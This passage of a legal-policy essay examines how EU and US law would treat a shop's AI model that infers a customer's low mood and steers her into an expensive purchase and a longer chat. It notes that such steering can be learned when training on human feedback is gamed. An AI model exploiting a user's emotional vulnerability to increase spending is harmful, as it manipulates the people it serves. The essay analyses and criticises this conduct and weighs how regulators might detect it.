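The company also needs a legal ground for training. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal ground for training in some cases. But in the Meta case, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive and unexpected. It is therefore unclear whether training on her twenty minutes is lawful.

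The EU may soon settle this in companies' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text adds an Article 88bis to the GDPR that would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many companies already rely on this basis to train AI, but whether they legally can has been disputed. Because the article also covers operating AI, it could help the shop defend its live mood scoring.

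Critics think the article is much more than a clarification. In *AI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb's response, Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's privacy. That may be too pessimistic, because the draft refers to the existing legitimate interests ground, which includes the balancing test. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little, since companies relying on that ground must already respect the right to object and put proper measures in place.

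White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes two other changes that would affect the shop. One would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The other would let websites place cookies without consent for audience measurement. A company might argue that timing how long customers read counts as audience measurement, but training a sales assistant on those times is a different purpose.

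The European Parliament isn't expected to adopt its position until February 2027, and the two institutions then have to negotiate. For now, the existing GDPR applies to the shop.

### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. All of these conditions must hold:

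| Condition | The espresso machine |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, since she didn't know that her mood affected the recommendation |
| It appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since she saw both prices |
| She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | Plausible, and the company's own tests might show it |
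| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Very unlikely, since she spent €205 more than she needed to |

The company could argue that nobody there intended to manipulate her, because the assistant learned its approach in training. This defence is weak because the ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their objective. The Commission also recognised in its 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques when training on human feedback is gamed. The analysts' knowledge weakens the defence further.

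The harm threshold is a much bigger obstacle to applying the ban. A single unnecessary purchase falls well short of it. But harm can accumulate, so the answer might change if she came back every week and spent €60 she couldn't afford, or €3,120 a year. According to the law's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws also isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Low mood isn't listed. Severe depression might qualify as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation, but this ban has the same harm threshold. So an assistant that exploits a customer's debts is more likely to break the law than one that exploits her grief, although grief may make her just as easy to influence.

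#### Whether this is emotion recognition

The AI Act's special rules for emotion recognition don't apply to most of what this assistant does. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, which comes from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The meaning of the words "horrible week" isn't biometric data, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that inferring emotion from written text is outside the definition.

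The same guidelines treat the way someone types as biometric, so the assistant would fall within the definition if it also judged her mood from her typing rhythm. It is less clear whether judging her mood from reading time or scrolling would qualify. A forty-second pause is behaviour, but it may be too crude to count as a characteristic of the person.

Even if the assistant fell within the definition, the Act would not ban it, because the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The company would have to tell customers that the system was operating and meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A voice assistant that detected the same sadness from a customer's tone would face these duties, while the text version would not. This distinction makes some sense as a protection for the body, since people control their voices less than their writing, but it is arbitrary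 as a protection against someone exploiting their mood.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions. The changes also add a ban on "nudifier" apps. The definition based on biometric data still applies.

### Who the Digital Services Act binds

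The Digital Services Act (DSA) seems to fit conversational recommenders better, because it covers both recommender systems and manipulative interfaces. It prohibits online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and the very largest must offer a version that doesn't use profiling. No platform may target advertising using profiles based on sensitive data.

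None of these rules apply to the kitchenware shop, because it sells only its own stock and so isn't an online platform. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public, such as a social network or a marketplace for independent sellers. The rules would apply if the same assistant worked for a large marketplace, but they might not stop it from steering customers towards a purchase. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the prohibition on manipulative interfaces excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, and consumer law covers this kind of steering.

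A marketplace could also lose its protection from liability for what users upload. On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice ruled on when online services lose this protection. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) explains that a service may lose it by playing an active role in how content reaches people, for instance by setting the parameters that determine what is visible. An assistant that picks one seller's espresso machine from thousands seems to play such a role. But the ruling concerned an older law, and the DSA is written on the assumption that platforms with recommenders can keep the protection, so the ruling's effect is unsettled. Losing the protection would matter if the machine were illegal or dangerous, but not if the only problem were that the customer was sad.

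### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 contains the strongest current rules against the sale itself. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any trader that targets EU consumers. In deciding whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives a similar example, in which a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly.

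Whether the directive protects the woman in Lyon depends partly on what caused her horrible week. A bereavement would probably be serious enough, but a run of bad meetings would not. The company must also have known about her situation. If it had scored her mood, it would be hard to believe that it didn't know, but a recommender can learn to exploit sad customers without producing a mood score. A company that never looked for the pattern could be in a better legal position than one whose analysts had found it.

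#### What the new proposal would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace this directive. It keeps the directive's prohibitions and adds rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design, personalisation and other practices. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until twelve months after the regulation came into force. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

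Several of its articles bear on the shop:

| Provision | Effect on the shopping assistant |
|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces (Article 10) | Prohibits them for every trader with an online interface, including this shop |
| Advertising based on profiling (Article 12) | Prohibits it if the profile uses sensitive data, so the status of low mood matters again |
| Personalised prices (Article 13) | Prohibits them if they are likely to harm someone whom the trader knows to be vulnerable |
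| Addictive features (Article 17) | Requires an off switch |
| Software that makes contracts (Article 26) | Requires the provider to disclose payments and conflicts of interest, if the assistant can buy things for her |

The proposal would also treat continued use of a service as a transactional decision, which unfair-practices law protects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of existing law. Consumer law could therefore apply to the twenty-minute chat even if she had bought nothing.

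They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The old test for vulnerability referred to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new one adds misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase taken from the rule on aggressive practices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) is less satisfied, arguing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that digital vulnerability depends on the situation and can come from exhaustion, loneliness or distress. A test that requires grave misfortune may therefore leave out people who are just having a very bad week.

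The main omission is a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes is absent from Article 12. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included such a ban. In its 2025 public consultation, the Commission also gave targeting that exploits "negative mental states" as an example of a harmful practice, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Without the ban, a regulator would have to rely on the general prohibition of manipulative interfaces, and a company would probably argue that a friendly sentence from a chatbot isn't interface design.

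The off switch may not help much either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the switch would cover features that a company designs to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee encouraging it. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that Article 17 mentions certain AI interactions alongside autoplay and streaks. But one long chat about a kettle is unlikely to count as compulsive use, and someone who doesn't know that the assistant is prolonging the conversation has no reason to look for a switch.

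Article 26 could be more useful. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that it would cover a retailer's own assistant if that assistant can conclude contracts without human intervention. Customers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. But if the provider had been paid for a suggestion or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, it would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation each time. This would prevent an assistant from ordering a sponsored product without the customer's knowledge, but the customer might still agree to buy it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels.

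Breaking any of these new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. Technology companies argued during the consultation that existing law already covers the harms. The 2005 directive may well prohibit what the shop did, but a regulator has to prove it by assessing what affected one customer's judgement, and Domínguez de Olazábal observes that such assessments haven't stopped deceptive design from spreading.

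### The same conversation in Seattle

If the customer lives in Seattle instead, no federal rule requires the shop to justify scoring an adult's mood, because the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Several states have passed chatbot laws, but lawmakers wrote them with companion chatbots in mind.

| Law | In force from | What it does about engagement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Requires reminders to take a break, at least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors |
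| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Restricts manipulative engagement techniques with minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Restricts techniques that maximise minors' engagement, such as pretending to be distressed when they leave |

California's law is the weakest of the three on this point. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

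The shopping assistant probably isn't covered by any of these laws. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations, and excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Washington and Oregon also focus on systems that simulate a continuing relationship. A single chat about a kettle doesn't qualify, but an assistant that asks next Thursday whether her week was any better comes closer, and a claimant could argue that it no longer does only customer service. Even then, the limits on engagement techniques would not protect her, because she is an adult.

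Washington's law could matter if a sixteen-year-old were writing to that more personal assistant in 2027. The law counts asking a minor to spend money to maintain the relationship with the chatbot as a manipulative technique. "I'd love it if we could make coffee together" might count as such a request, though "You've earned something nice" doesn't.

Washington's My Health My Data Act fits the Seattle customer's case better than any of the chatbot laws. It covers information about a person's mental health, even when a company infers it from data unrelated to health. A company needs consent to collect such information unless collecting it is necessary to provide something the consumer requested, and a low-mood score isn't necessary for selling a kettle. The shop could still argue, as it would in Lyon, that a bad mood isn't a health condition.

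#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The assistant said nothing false about the machine, so the FTC would have to rely on what the company left out or what it promised about privacy. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information for advertising despite promising to keep it private. The FTC would find it harder to make such a case against a shop that had promised nothing about how it uses information on customers' moods.

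A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. If the assistant persuades 100,000 customers to spend an average of $40 each on things they didn't want, they lose $4 million in total. The shop would argue that customers can avoid the loss by closing the chat or returning what they bought. But customers can't guard against influence they don't know about, although they can at least see the price, which they couldn't do with a hidden charge.

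In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post, FTC staff warned companies against using people's trust in chatbots to steer them into harmful decisions about purchases and other matters. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued these orders to collect information. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the orders do not cover shops.

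### Whether broad rules would ban useful personalisation

Suppose a competitor's assistant receives the same message, infers the same low mood and replies, "Sorry to hear that. This kettle is €35 and can be with you tomorrow." It has used what it inferred to keep the conversation short. A law against inferring mood from text would ban this assistant too, even though it treated her better than an assistant that noticed nothing would have.

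Broad rules on design have the same problem. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published before the proposal, called for a ban on design that serves companies' commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy. Every shop arranges its goods to make money, so a retailer would struggle to know in advance which recommendations were illegal. Businesses already complain about this uncertainty. Goodwin (2025) points out that a practice meant to retain customers may be manipulative under the DSA or the GDPR but permissible under consumer law.

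The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that enjoying personalised recommendations is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing how to hold them online. She adds that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This figure excludes respondents who opposed action, so it doesn't show what most people want. Her first point is stronger, because a company can offer good recommendations without rewarding its model for longer chats.

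A narrower rule could allow an assistant to use a customer's mood to help with her request, but prohibit it from using her mood to increase her spending or prolong the chat. A regulator could test this without reading anyone's conversations. It could send an assistant 1,000 requests for a kettle, half of them including a sentence about a horrible week. If the top suggestion cost an average of €38 without the sentence and €95 with it, the regulator could ask the company to explain the difference.

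This test would still get some cases wrong. A depressed customer might prefer the more expensive kettle because it is easier to use, and a legitimate gift suggestion could raise the average. The company should have a chance to show that the difference serves customers, for instance with low return rates. It can produce that evidence much more easily than she can.

### What the company could get away with

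| What the company does | EU, December 2026 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats warmly and truthfully recommends a dearer product | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fails to tell her that it scores her mood | Unlawful | Unlawful under some state laws, or if it contradicts a promise |
| Responds to her mood within the chat, without consent | Uncertain | Mostly allowed |
| Stores "depressed" in her profile without explicit consent | Almost certainly unlawful | Depends on the state |
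| Trains on her engagement without consent | Uncertain, and the EU may soon make it easier | Mostly allowed |
| Uses her low mood to sell her more | Uncertain under consumer law, and banned by the AI Act only if significant harm is likely | Uncertain, and only the FTC's general powers clearly apply |
| Falsely claims that the machine is the last in stock | Unlawful | Unlawful |

In both places, the law is clearest about what the company hides, stores or lies about, and least clear about the steering that cost her €205. If the company wrote an honest privacy notice, discarded each mood score at the end of the chat and told no lies, it would remove the easiest grounds for a complaint, but its assistant could still steer people who came for a kettle towards espresso machines.
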